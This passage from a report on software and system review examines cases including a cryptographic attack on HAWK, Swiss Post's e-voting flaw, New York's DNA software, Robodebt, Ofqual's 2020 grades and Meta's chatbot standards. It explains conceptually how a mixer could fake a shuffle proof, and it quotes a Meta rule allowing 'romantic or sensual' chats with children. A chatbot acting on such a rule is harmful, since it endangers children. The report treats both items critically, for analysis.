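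No company has tried this yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take three months and require about 1,000 hours from the auditors and 150 from the company. They hope two auditors would give the same rating at least 90 percent of the time. The safety researchers in the *TASTE* study agreed far less often about research plans, though it may be easier to judge whether people can explain their own work.

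A modest number of audits can reliably detect only a widespread problem. If a quarter of all contributions would fail, 17 random audits have a 99 percent chance of including at least one failure. If 5 percent would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. By the same reasoning as for clean test runs, if a company passes 17 random audits in a row, up to 16 percent of its contributions could still fail.

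External auditors may also depend on the company for money or access, a problem shared by other outside auditors of AI companies. Staff may cram before the meeting, although the short notice and follow-up questions make this harder.

The most important limit of a comprehension audit is that people can fully understand a bad piece of work. In a second invented example, an engineer discards an odd test result and admits having no good reason for it. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer understands what happened and what remains unexplained. A team that could explain every line of the welfare scorer would also pass, even if the law forbade the home visits. The audit can make someone's approval of the code more meaningful, but it can't replace a review of the system's purpose.

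### Flaws that outlived expert review

Experts who understand a system well can still overlook a serious flaw in it. HAWK, a method for signing digital documents, was a candidate for a US standard designed to resist quantum computers and had survived two years of expert review. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026), Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in computer use. HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, according to PostQuantum.com in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (September 2026).

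In October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used models from OpenAI and Google (The Next Web, *PHP rushes out emergency patches...*, October 2026).

Both cases show that a long period without a serious finding does not prove a system is safe. HAWK's weakness was a design fault, and the experts missed the attack even though they had been reviewing the design itself, which is a highly technical form of conceptual review. If they had all been trained to try similar attacks, adding more experts with the same training might not have helped much.

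The cases are much weaker evidence of how well people review in general. To judge that, one would also need to know how many flaws human reviewers had removed from PHP, how many weak signature schemes they had rejected, and how many AI searches had found nothing. Those failed searches are unlikely to make the news. People took part in both discoveries, so neither directly compares human and AI reviewers. It is also unclear whether AI succeeded because it looked at the problem differently or because it searched for longer. The experts might have found the HAWK attack themselves if they had spent as much effort on the same idea.

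Experts may also have examined PHP's faulty code less than the language's age and importance suggest. Anyone can read the source code, but perhaps no one had recently studied those lines. Once a change has been reviewed and merged, nobody may have a reason to read it again until something breaks. AI makes it easier to reread old code, including code that people approved long before such tools existed.

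The two discoveries had very different consequences because only PHP was in use. HAWK's designers could withdraw it, but PHP was already running on millions of websites when word of its flaws leaked early. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget reported in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). By October 26, attacks had succeeded against a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass exploitation (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, October 2026).

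## Case reports: independent reviews of the code

Anyone could read HAWK's design or PHP's source code. Most organisations keep their code private, so outsiders can review it only if the owner, a law or a court gives them access. The terms of that access affect what reviewers can find and whom they can tell.

### Swiss Post's voting system

Swiss Post, the national postal service, had provided online voting to four cantons since 2016, using software from Scytl. By 2019 it had a new version that a canton could offer to all its voters. Swiss law required this version to produce mathematical proof that nobody had altered the votes, and required publication of the source code. Swiss Post published the code on 7 February 2019, after it had passed certification.

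Less than five weeks later, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve* (Lewis, Pereira and Teague, 2019) showed that an insider could change votes and still produce a proof that passed every check.

The flaw was in the step that keeps votes secret. Votes arrive encrypted, and before they are decrypted, a series of servers called mixers shuffles them so that nobody can link a vote to a voter. Each mixer also re-encrypts the votes, which makes them look completely different, so nobody can tell by looking whether a dishonest operator has replaced some of them. Each mixer therefore has to prove that it passed on the same votes it received.

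The proof relies on commitments, which work like sealed envelopes. The mixer commits to numbers before it receives a random challenge, and must answer the challenge using the same numbers. If the mixer can open an envelope to show a different number from the one it put in, the proof is worthless.

In a simplified version with one number, the mixer uses two public values, H and G. To commit to a number a, it picks a random number r and publishes

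C = H^r × G^a

The operator can later reveal a and r, and anyone can check that they produce C. But if the operator knows a secret number e for which G = H^e, then C equals H^(r + ea), and any values of a and r that give the same total r + ea will also produce C. For example, if e is 3, r is 2 and a is 5, the total is 17. The operator can pretend that a was 4 and r was 5, because 5 + 3 × 4 is also 17.

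With the very large numbers in a real system, nobody can feasibly work out e from H and G alone. But each mixer made its own public values by raising a fixed number to random exponents, and anyone who kept those exponents could calculate e. The security of the proof depended on the program erasing the exponents from memory, which no auditor could confirm afterwards.

Lewis and colleagues demonstrated the attack on four votes, two for one candidate and one each for two others. They switched one of the leading candidate's votes to a rival, who then won, and the proof still passed verification. An attacker would need to control the first mixer and know the random numbers used to encrypt the votes being changed, which malware on voters' computers could supply. The last mixer could cheat without those numbers, but only under certain election settings. Fixing the flaw required the system to derive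 its public values by a published procedure that reveals no exponents, and every auditor to check that it had done so.

Scytl, like the certifiers, had missed the flaw. It had a formal proof that the system was secure, and Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to think the proof contained an error, but the proof assumed that the shuffle was sound. Haines, Lewis and colleagues add in *How not to prove your election outcome* that the specification itself described the unsafe way of generating the values, so the flaw was in the design. An auditor who only compared the code with the specification would have found that they matched. The program contained code for generating the values safely but did not use it here. As far as Haines and colleagues know, none of the official auditors noticed.

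Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified* states that the error was already discovered in 2017 and that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) disputed this account. If Swiss Post was right, an earlier review had found the error, but nobody had checked that it was fully corrected.

Thomas Haines in Norway and Rolf Haenni in Bern each found the same flaw independently of Lewis and colleagues, which suggests the flaw was not especially hard to find for someone who knew this branch of cryptography and could read the code.

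While these researchers read the code, about 3,200 people from 137 countries attacked a running copy of the system in a public intrusion test. The results, reported in Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019), depended heavily on the method of review.

| | Attacks on the running system | Reading the published code |
|---|---|---|
| Findings submitted | 173 | 84 |
| Findings accepted | 16 | 28 |
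| Critical findings | 0 | 3 |

The attackers were trying to break in from outside, whereas the flaw in the shuffle would have helped someone already inside. Swiss Post pointed out that exploiting it would have required control of its secured infrastructure and help from several insiders. This affects how likely an attack was, but the proof was meant to let people check the result without trusting all of those insiders.

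The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Release of source code leads to discovery of flaw* (2019) stated that the new version, which had never been used in a real vote, did not meet the legal requirements. Later that month, researchers reported another flaw, which also affected the version already in use. It concerned the codes that let voters check whether the system has recorded their choice correctly. According to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Federal Chancellery to review e-voting* (2019), there was no sign that anyone had manipulated earlier votes. Swiss Post withdrew the system from the vote on 19 May and in July gave up the older version, which had first been used in real votes three years before the public review.

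Publication also helped voters in Australia. Haines and colleagues report that during a state election in New South Wales, Scytl software there was found to have some of the same flaws. Its code was not open to public review at the time.

### How Switzerland has reviewed the system since

The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Redesign and relaunch of trials* (2020) concluded that the existing controls had not been effective enough. Until then, the system's provider had commissioned most of the examinations, usually from accredited bodies, so the examiners lacked what NASA calls managerial independence. The Chancellery decided to commission most examinations itself and to choose examiners for their expertise, including in cryptography, instead of their accreditation.

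These examinations began in July 2021 and cover the cryptographic protocol, the software, the infrastructure and operations, and resistance to intrusion. The Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems* lists ten rounds of published reports between April 2022 and May 2026. Swiss rules also require public source code and a permanent bug bounty, which pays outsiders who report faults.

The examiners have continued to find serious flaws. One would have let an attacker make an honest server shuffle and decrypt only some of the votes in a ballot box. This threatens secrecy because decrypting a small enough group of votes can reveal how those people voted. The examiners noted that the system would have detected such an attack and that a patch had fixed the flaw. In the public intrusion test of July 2026, Swiss Post confirmed 6 of 85 reports (Dauner 2026, *Hacker test passed*). None of the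 six was critical, though one described a flaw that could have made the voting server unavailable.

Even so, the system has failed in ways unrelated to faked proofs. During the national elections of October 2023, a software error prevented the cantons from decrypting the electronic votes on the weekend of the count. Swiss Post issued a patch, and three cantons asked an outside firm to confirm that it did not affect the result or the secrecy of the votes. The firm's report, Oechslin's *Review of code changes in e-voting-1.3.2.4* (2023), is dated that same Sunday. A small patch may not need a long review, but nobody could have examined the whole system in that time.

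In March 2026, Basel-Stadt could not count 2,048 electronic votes because all the keys to the electronic ballot box failed, according to Swissinfo's *E-voting debacle in Basel* (2026). The canton suspended its trial until the end of the year and ordered an external investigation. Swissinfo also reported that prosecutors opened a criminal inquiry after finding what they called initial grounds to suspect electoral fraud. If the cause was how people handled the keys, no review of the code would have found it.

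### New York's DNA software

In 2010, New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner developed the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST) to analyse samples containing DNA from several people. FST estimates how much more likely the DNA evidence would be if the suspect had contributed to the sample than if an unknown person had. For more than five years, defence teams asked in vain for an expert to review the code, even under a court order that would have kept it secret. Over that period, the city used FST in more than 1,300 criminal cases.

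In 2016, a court let a defence expert, Nathan Adams, read FST's source code for a federal criminal case. *Independent Testing of Software Used in the Criminal Justice System* describes this as the first review of the code and reports that he found a hidden function. The function could leave some of the DNA data out of the calculation, including data that might help the defence. *An examination of aspects of the probabilistic genotyping tool* (Gasston, Kruijver and colleagues, 2020) addresses the criticism that the software gave no signal when it left data out.

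Leaving out a small part of the data can change the result greatly, because programs of this kind multiply the evidence from separate places on the DNA. Suppose the data at three places are each 10 times as likely if the suspect contributed, and the data at a fourth are one-twentieth as likely. The combined figure is 10 × 10 × 10 / 20, or 50. Without the fourth place, it is 1,000.

The laboratory's validation studies did not cover later changes to the program. *Quantifying the Impact of Post-Validation Modifications to Forensic Statistical Tool (FST)* (Adams, Lorenz and colleagues, 2019) examined such changes, which had seemed minor. A court that relied on the validation studies was relying on tests of an earlier version of the program than the one that produced the evidence.

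A protective order kept Adams's findings secret until Judge Valerie Caproni lifted it at the request of the news organisation ProPublica, which published the code, as Digital.NYC reported. Until then, people convicted in other cases with the help of FST could not use his findings.

Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues (2019) found in *The Right To Confront Your Accuser* that the function dropped data from 104 of 439 samples (23.7 percent) and made people whose DNA was not in a sample look more like contributors. Adams was one of the researchers, so the study does not independently confirm his review. It also does not show that 23.7 percent of verdicts were wrong, because in some cases the program's result may have changed too little to matter, and in others the jury had different evidence. But a defendant could not make or answer either argument without knowing that the function existed.

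### Toyota's throttle software

In Switzerland and New York, outside reviewers found faults that earlier checks had missed. In the dispute over Toyota's electronic throttle, two groups of outside experts examined the software after the cars were on the road and seemed to reach opposite conclusions.

Drivers had reported that their Toyotas accelerated on their own. Toyota and the US road-safety regulator had blamed sticking accelerator pedals and floor mats that trapped the pedals. In 2010, the regulator asked NASA whether the electronics could also be responsible. NASA's engineers analysed more than 280,000 lines of code in about ten months. In 2011, they reported to the regulator that they had identified no electronic fault that could explain dangerous, high-speed acceleration.

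NASA also warned that the system was too complex for anyone to prove that it could not cause unintended acceleration, and that failing to find a fault did not clear it. The US transportation secretary, Ray LaHood, was less careful and announced that there was no electronic cause.

Michael Barr, a specialist in software built into machines, reviewed the code as an expert witness for people suing Toyota. He and his team had about 18 months to study it in a guarded room with no internet connection. In October 2013, Barr told an Oklahoma jury that one corrupted bit of memory could stop a software task that helped control the throttle. The same task ran several of the checks meant to detect such a failure, so the throttle could stay open. The case concerned the crash of a 2005 Camry, which killed a passenger and injured the driver. The jury held Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation.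 Toyota settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages.

Part of the disagreement came from what each team knew about the car. NASA believed that the main processor's memory had built-in protection that detected and corrected corrupted bits. Barr testified that the 2005 Camry lacked it. An engineer who believes that the hardware will repair corrupted memory has little reason to investigate the effects of uncorrected errors.

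Barr also had more time and could start from NASA's published work. Running the cars longer would have been a poor substitute for reading the code. If a fault occurs once in 10 million hours of driving, it will occur about every 25 days among 400,000 drivers who each drive an hour a day, but engineers who ran ten cars day and night for 300 days would have less than a 1 percent chance of seeing it.

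NASA was looking for a fault that could account for the reported incidents, while Barr's review was evidence for a jury deciding whether a defect had more likely than not caused one particular crash. Barr could describe a way for the software to fail, but he couldn't show directly that it had happened because such a failure would leave no lasting record in the car. Both reviews could therefore be sound, even though NASA did not find a cause and Barr found a possible one.

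Barr's conclusions warrant caution because the plaintiffs had hired him, Toyota disputed his account, and his full report remained confidential. Other engineers can read his testimony but cannot check most of it against the code. NASA's report is public, though some passages were removed.

### Knight Capital's missing second check

A much simpler review might have prevented an enormous loss at the American trading firm Knight Capital. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Knight had prepared new software for sending customers' orders to the stock market. The software was meant to run on eight servers, but in the days before the launch a technician copied it to only seven.

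The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched this function on. When trading opened on 1 August 2012, orders with that setting started the old function on the eighth server. The function was supposed to stop once it had filled a customer's order, but in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested the function, so it kept sending orders.

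While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight sent millions of orders to the market in about 45 minutes. It lost more than $460 million. During the emergency, its staff made the problem worse by removing the new software from the seven servers where it worked properly, which started the old function there too.

The SEC found that no second technician had reviewed the deployment and that Knight had no written procedure requiring such a review. A colleague who compared the eight servers would probably have seen the difference within minutes, and would not have needed to be independent of the firm or to read much code. An automatic comparison could also have found it. Before the market opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but the firm had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Knight paid a $12 million penalty.

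A review of only the new code might not have prevented the loss, because the new code worked on the servers that had it. The reviewer would also have had to check what else the reused setting could switch on and whether every server would receive the change.

### Access, time and freedom to publish

Reviewers needed the source code to find the Swiss, New York and Toyota faults, but they also need to know that the code and equipment they examine are the ones people will use. Scytl's proof assumed a sound shuffle, which the program did not have, and New York's validation studies could not cover later changes to FST. NASA was misinformed about the car's memory, and Knight's eighth server was running old software. The Swiss redesign requires a traceable method of building and installing the voting software, so examiners can confirm that the installed version is the one they approved.

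Reviewers need enough time before launch, and the experts who advised the Chancellery wanted examinations to finish early enough to leave time for repairs as well. They also thought the authorities should agree in advance how to handle faults found late. Otherwise, officials would have to decide how much risk to accept just when cancelling the vote was most inconvenient. In the experts' view, minor risks need not stop a vote, but officials should not accept errors in the cryptographic protocol or in the code that implements it.

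Restrictions on publishing can be reasonable, because attackers can use a published flaw before its owner has repaired it, as many people feared when word of PHP's flaws leaked early. Swiss Post's terms of access in 2019 prohibited researchers from publishing a vulnerability until 45 days after their last exchange with the owners about it. Each new message would restart the count, so a long correspondence could have postponed publication until after the May vote. Lewis and colleagues did not accept these terms and instead used an unofficial copy of the code, which researchers with official access confirmed was genuine. They then agreed a timetable for disclosure with Swiss Post and the Chancellery.

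The experts who later advised the Chancellery opposed any non-disclosure agreement for the source code. For other systems, a fixed disclosure deadline that further messages cannot extend would be a reasonable compromise. It would give the owner time to repair a fault, but not the power to decide whether the public ever hears of it. A secret review can still protect users if the owner acts on it, but in New York secrecy also kept the findings from other defendants.

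These cases can't show how often independent code review works, because nobody chose them at random. The Toyota and Knight Capital cases became famous because of deaths and financial losses. Suppose 100 organisations have their code reviewed before launch. In 30, the reviewers find a serious fault and the developers quietly repair it. In 5 others, the reviewers miss a serious fault and a scandal follows. A researcher who collects scandals will find the 5 failed reviews and none of the successful ones, although the reviewers caught 30 of the 35 serious faults.

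The selection of reported cases can also make code review look more effective than it is. Reviews that find nothing rarely attract attention, and faults in secret code go unreported when no outsider has read it. The reported cases also favour faults that a programmer can recognise. A code review would not have caught the problem with Robodebt, an Australian scheme, because its program correctly applied an unlawful method of calculating welfare debts.

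The Swiss examinations are better evidence than a collection of scandals because the Chancellery publishes reports on successive versions, which include faults that nobody has exploited. If other agencies did the same for every system they reviewed, researchers could count the serious faults that reviewers found before launch and those that were discovered only afterwards.

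## Case reports: faulty ideas in working programs

Robodebt's program divided people's income as its designers intended, and that design caused the harm. There were similar faults in a health score used by American hospitals, in the grades England awarded when it cancelled exams in 2020, and in Meta's rules for its chatbots. A reader could have spotted each fault in an honest plain-language description.

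### Australia's Robodebt

By law, an Australian's income support for each fortnight depends on what she earned in that fortnight. The tax office has only the total each employer paid her over a longer period, often the whole financial year. Under Robodebt, which began with pilots in 2015, the Department of Human Services compared the tax office's figures with what people had declared. If the two differed and the person did not explain why, the program spread the employer's figure evenly over the period. It then recorded a debt for each fortnight in which this average was too high for the benefit paid.

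Suppose someone earns $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, or 13 fortnights. She then loses her job and claims benefit for the other 13, correctly declaring no income. Her employer reports $13,000 for the year. The program divides this by 26 and records her as earning $500 in every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 (an invented rate), she appears to have received $200 too much in each of the 13 fortnights she claimed. The department demands $2,600, plus the scheme's 10 percent penalty, although she owes nothing.

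Averaging gives the right answer for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight. Before Robodebt, compliance officers used it only in limited circumstances, often with the person's agreement. They reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year and could ask employers for exact figures. Robodebt's planners intended to review 866,857 cases with as little staff time as possible. By late January 2017, 76 percent of the people in the online system had debts based on averages, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

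Recovering real overpayments was lawful, but the program's design was faulty. An annual income total cannot show whether someone was overpaid in a particular fortnight, and the law did not let the department demand money on that evidence alone. The program also had coding faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared, and it counted some earnings twice when it failed to match employers' names. A code review might have caught these faults, but fixing them would have left the income averaging in place.

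### What became of the legal advice

Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission traces the early warnings almost hour by hour in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). Human Services ran the payments, and the separate Department of Social Services was responsible for policy and law. Officials from the two departments discussed the idea in October 2014. One Social Services official later recalled thinking it was laughable, and another said it was so bad that he wanted to swear, but neither told Human Services.

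On 7 November 2014, policy staff at Social Services advised colleagues that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, that the debts could be wrong, and that they could not see how anyone would defend them in a tribunal or court. On 18 December, a departmental lawyer added, in one cautious sentence, that such a debt "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework". Nobody passed this advice on to Human Services before Christmas.

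Human Services' own staff had tried averaging on past records and noted that it increased debts by 13.06 percent. Since the law required fortnightly figures, this was a good reason to check whose debts had grown and why. In January 2015, the department asked its lawyers three questions about sending people online and applying the results automatically. The lawyers answered them, but none of the questions was about whether averaging was lawful. A staff member drafted a question about averaging on 22 January, and her director replied, "Just hold on this at the moment."

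By then, Social Services had objected in writing. On the same day, one of its managers, Andrew Whitecross, repeated the objections by phone to Mark Withnell, the Human Services manager responsible for the proposal. Whitecross testified that Withnell did not dispute them but said that his department lacked the staff to collect fortnightly details, and that a narrower scheme would not save the estimated $1.2 billion.

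The warning reached Scott Morrison, then the social services minister, who signed a brief on 20 February stating that Social Services had advised that the law would need to change. He agreed that the departments should work on this. A week later, Withnell had his staff rewrite the budget proposal. They deleted the explanation that the program would distribute income equally over the period of employment, and wrote that the new approach "will not change how income is assessed". They also marked on a checklist that no new legislation was needed. A Cabinet committee approved the scheme on 25 March without being told about the averaging or the legal problem.

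The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Withnell had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading Social Services officials, and that Serena Wilson, a senior Social Services official, had done so by misleading the Ombudsman. The Ombudsman had investigated the scheme in 2017 and concluded that it followed the law. The Commission found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated, including Morrison, and did not have enough admissible evidence to refer anyone for prosecution.

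The department could also have stopped after the pilots. Only about 40 percent of people in them got in touch after the department wrote to them, so the program would probably use averages for most of the rest. The department launched the full online system in September 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots. By the end of that year, journalists were reporting on people who first heard of a false debt from a debt collector, and on a young man's suicide.

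In August 2018, an outside law firm gave Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had it finalised. The government stopped raising debts based only on averages in November 2019, five years after the first written warning. It later repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts.

The conceptual review by policy staff and a lawyer in 2014 found the fault in the idea. But the reviewers could only advise, and the officials promoting the scheme controlled what Cabinet read. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that any legal advice on whether a proposal needs new legislation accompany every version of the proposal sent to other agencies or Cabinet ministers. It also recommended that agencies publish the rules behind automated decisions so that independent experts could examine them.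 According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission, the recommendations on the budget process are now in force.

Attaching the advice would probably have helped in 2015. Ministers would have seen a warning about averaging next to a proposal that no longer mentioned it, and someone might have asked why. The rule works less well if officials avoid written advice, as the director did when he held back the question about averaging.

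### A health score that predicted cost

Many American health systems use commercial risk scores to decide which patients with complex needs should get extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used score with the records of 43,539 White and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically identified patients who scored above the 97th percentile for its extra-help programme.

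The score was supposed to identify the patients with the greatest health needs, but it predicted how much their care would cost. A patient who has trouble getting care costs less than an equally sick patient who sees a doctor often, so she gets a lower score. Among patients at the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients 3.8. Black patients made up 17.7 percent of those selected automatically. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that correcting the disparity would raise their share to 46.5 percent.

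This was a design fault. A programmer could confirm that the code predicted cost, as specified, and a statistician could confirm that it did so fairly accurately. Even a simple test for racial bias might have been reassuring, as the hospital's averages show.

| Average for the hospital's patients | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score (percentile) | 50 | 52 |
| Active chronic illnesses | 1.20 | 1.90 |
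| Cost of care | $7,540 | $8,442 |

Dividing cost by the number of illnesses gives about $6,300 per illness for White patients and $4,400 for Black patients. This comparison is crude, since some illnesses cost more than others, but a reviewer who could not read code could have made it in a minute if someone had told her that the score predicted cost. An auditor who compared only the scores, however, might have concluded that the program slightly favoured Black patients.

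Correcting the fault meant predicting something else. Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* reports that a score that no longer relied on cost alone reduced the bias by 84 percent. Jacobs and Wallach call the original problem a lack of construct validity, because cost was a poor measure of need.

There seems to be no public record of a warning about this score before its launch, or of any review that considered the choice to predict cost. Obermeyer and colleagues could identify the cause because they had the score's inputs, its predictions and data on the patients' later health, a combination outside researchers rarely get. By industry estimates, health systems apply tools of this type to about 200 million people a year, so many hospitals could have asked what their score predicted.

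### England's exam grades in 2020

The government cancelled exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, so Ofqual, England's exam regulator, had to find another way to award grades. Teachers estimated each pupil's grade and ranked the pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's model then assigned grades mainly from these rankings and the school's past results.

In a simplified version, a school has 20 chemistry pupils a year, and two of them usually get an A. The model gives an A to the two pupils ranked highest. If five pupils are good enough for an A this year, three of them get a lower grade, and nothing they have done can change that. The real model also used pupils' earlier exam results, but only to adjust the grades available to the class as a whole.

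The program did this correctly, so the fault was in the design. The method was suited to keeping each school's results close to those of earlier years, which helped prevent a national rise in grades. It was much less suited to working out what a particular pupil would have achieved.

Sharon Witherspoon (2020), a vice president of the Royal Statistical Society, emailed Ofqual on 9 April, four months before the results. The email was later published as *RSS alerts Ofqual to the statistical issues relating to exam grading*. In a statement in early August, the Royal Statistical Society (2020) questioned the heavy reliance on rankings and schools' past results. It noted that rankings are particularly uncertain for pupils in the middle of a class, and that statisticians have methods to account for this uncertainty.

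The society had also proposed two of its fellows, chosen partly because they had no ties to exam regulators or exam boards, to help with the model. Ofqual wanted them to sign a confidentiality agreement first. Ashby and Witherspoon wrote to the statistics regulator that they accepted secrecy about schools' data and the models under test, but that the agreement would have stopped the fellows from commenting on the final model for years (five, according to Civil Service World). They said Ofqual never formally answered their questions about the terms.

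Ofqual (2020) rejected both points. Its chair, Roger Taylor, wrote that the agreement prevented people only from disclosing confidential information shared within the group, not from commenting on the model (Research Live, *Ofqual hits back at RSS A-level criticisms*).

Both readings may be partly right. An adviser who may criticise a model but not mention what she learned about it in meetings can say little more than an outsider could. The two sides already agreed that the fellows should keep quiet while the work was under way. Ofqual had four months to write a sentence setting out what they could say after results day, which might have settled the matter.

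Ofqual tested its model before using it and published the tests on the day it released A-level grades. It had tried several methods, checking how well each reproduced the 2019 grades. Teachers had not ranked pupils in 2019, so the tests used the order of pupils' actual exam marks instead. A reader could notice, without seeing the code, that Ofqual had tested the model with nearly perfect rankings and then used it with teachers' guesses.

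England published its A-level results on 13 August. Two days earlier, after a week of protest, Scotland had abandoned grades produced by a similar method. Ofqual dropped its algorithm on 17 August and used teachers' assessments instead. The statistics regulator then agreed to review how the developers had worked, according to the Royal Statistical Society's *RSS secures review of exam grading algorithm*.

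Two more statisticians might not have prevented this, because any method would have given many pupils the wrong grade, and teachers' assessments contain errors too. But independent advisers could have told Ofqual, while it still had time to plan for appeals, how many individual grades were likely to be wrong.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, approved the standards for the company's chatbots, according to the standards document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. The document ran to more than 200 pages and set out what behaviour staff and contractors should accept from the chatbots they were building and training. Reuters obtained it in 2025 and reported on it in a story reprinted in Dawn as *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids*.

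One rule, which Senator Edward Markey quoted in a letter to Meta, made it "acceptable to engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Another allowed statements that demean people because of characteristics such as race. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. PC Gamer reported that the company called those passages "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies".

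This was a purpose fault in a specification. A contractor who checked a chatbot's reply against the standards would have had to accept a romantic message to a child. Better code would only have made the chatbot follow the rule more reliably. The rule removed a reason for anyone at Meta to stop such messages, though it does not show how often chatbots sent them.

It isn't publicly known why the reviewers approved the rule. They may have missed it. Reading 200 pages at three minutes a page takes ten hours. Reviewers can also easily overlook a problem nobody has told them to look for, as most did with the logged password. A lawyer reading for legal risk and an engineer reading for clarity could both pass over a sentence that would horrify them if they were asked to consider what a chatbot may say to a child.

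Alternatively, some reviewers may have noticed the rule and accepted it, or objected and lost the argument. Meta's statement that the passages were mistakes fits the first explanation better, but the company had an interest in saying so. In either case, approval from several departments offered less protection than it seemed to. The reviewers all worked for the company whose product they were judging, so none had managerial or financial independence.

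Meta also said that its existing policies prohibited sexualised role play between adults and minors. A reviewer who read those policies alongside the new standards could have asked whether the two were consistent. The Decoder later reported that Meta had updated its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers.

### Were the faults obvious only in hindsight?

One objection is that warnings found after a scandal look wise only because people know the outcome and have forgotten the false alarms. Large organisations receive many warnings, most of which may concern harms that never happen, and an official who stopped every project that a colleague disliked would never launch anything.

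The objection is weaker if someone warned of the actual fault before launch and described something others could have checked at the time.

| Case | Earliest dated warning | Did it identify the fault? | Could anyone have checked it before launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 7 November 2014, before the pilots | Yes | Yes, with simple arithmetic and a firm legal opinion |
| Health score | None known | – | Yes, by comparing costs with illnesses |
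| Exam grades | 9 April 2020, four months before results | Largely, by early August at the latest | Partly, using earlier years' results |
| Meta's rules | None known about this rule | – | Yes, by reading the rule |

Robodebt is the clearest case. Social Services said that most of the proposals from Human Services would need new legislation, but that it felt "particularly strongly" about this one. Its staff also predicted what went wrong, including debts that were too high and decisions that would not hold up in court.

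In January 2015, an official could honestly have been unsure whether averaging was lawful. The lawyer had written only that it "may not" be consistent with the law, and staff at Human Services had found a section of the Act that they thought allowed it. The Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, did not give an opinion until September 2019. But that uncertainty was a reason to ask the Solicitor-General in 2015, and officials who believed averaging was lawful could have defended it openly in the budget proposal. Officials could also have seen at the time that earning $13,000 in half a year does not show any income in the other half.

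The objection is stronger for the exam grades. The statisticians identified real weaknesses, but they could not offer a method that would grade every pupil correctly, and Ofqual had only months to choose one. The public's anger looks more predictable in hindsight, but it was no longer a surprise by 11 August, when Scotland withdrew its moderated grades.

When a journalist asked about a few sentences, Meta decided that they should never have been there. The company had not learned of any new outcome, so the case does not depend on hindsight. Markey wrote that he was "again" urging the company to keep minors away from its chatbots, but his earlier appeal concerned children's access in general and is only weak evidence that anyone foresaw this particular rule.

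These cases came to light through scandals, so they don't show how often warnings are right. Without that figure, an official can judge a warning by how easy it is to test. Testing Social Services' warning about averaging would have taken an afternoon with a few dozen old files, and testing its legal objection would have taken one clear question to a lawyer.

The objection is hardest to answer for the health score. Predicting cost was standard in the industry, the records needed to expose the problem were private, and no known critic had pointed to it before launch. A nurse or patient might have asked whether people who struggle to see a doctor would look healthier than they were. But a panel of reviewers might also have accepted cost as a reasonable measure, as the hospitals that bought the score apparently did.

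## Case reports: advisory panels and whether they were heeded

A panel may be unable to stop a system it objects to. Many public bodies and companies ask panels for advice before a launch, but few leave enough records for an outsider to compare the advice with what happened next. Such records exist for a committee that advises West Midlands Police in England and a council that represented people on benefits in Amsterdam.

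### West Midlands Police's data ethics committee

In 2018, West Midlands Police set up a laboratory to build data tools, including programs that forecast who will commit serious crimes. The following year, the Police and Crime Commissioner, the elected official who oversees the force, created a data ethics committee to advise the laboratory. The committee's members include police representatives, local lay people, and academics in law, computer science and philosophy. They are unpaid, meet in private every three months, and publish most of their papers. The committee has no budget or powers, and the chief constable or the commissioner decides whether a project goes ahead.

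*Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024) evaluates the committee using 26 interviews, the minutes and an inspection of two of the laboratory's tools. Marion Oswald, who led the evaluation, has chaired the committee since it began, so the favourable findings warrant some caution. But the evaluation also includes interviews with people who thought the committee had too little or too much effect.

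The committee's clearest success concerned Most Serious Violence, a program meant to predict who would commit an offence with a gun or knife within two years. It was part of a national project funded by the Home Office. One police interviewee recalled offering the committee a "fifty four percent prediction" about a named person and being told repeatedly that this was not good enough. An error then turned up in the code, and the true figure was much lower. The police shelved the project, partly because of the committee's objections.

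The project team, not the committee, found the coding error while evaluating its own work, according to a committee member in written exchanges from May 2020, published in the West Midlands Police and Crime Commissioner's *Ethics Committee* (2020). That technical check gave one reason to stop. The committee's conceptual review gave another, which fixing the code would not have resolved, because the committee also doubted whether police records contain enough of the relevant information to predict violence at all. By then the team was already looking for a new version of the idea, and a member complained that it had started before asking why the first one failed.

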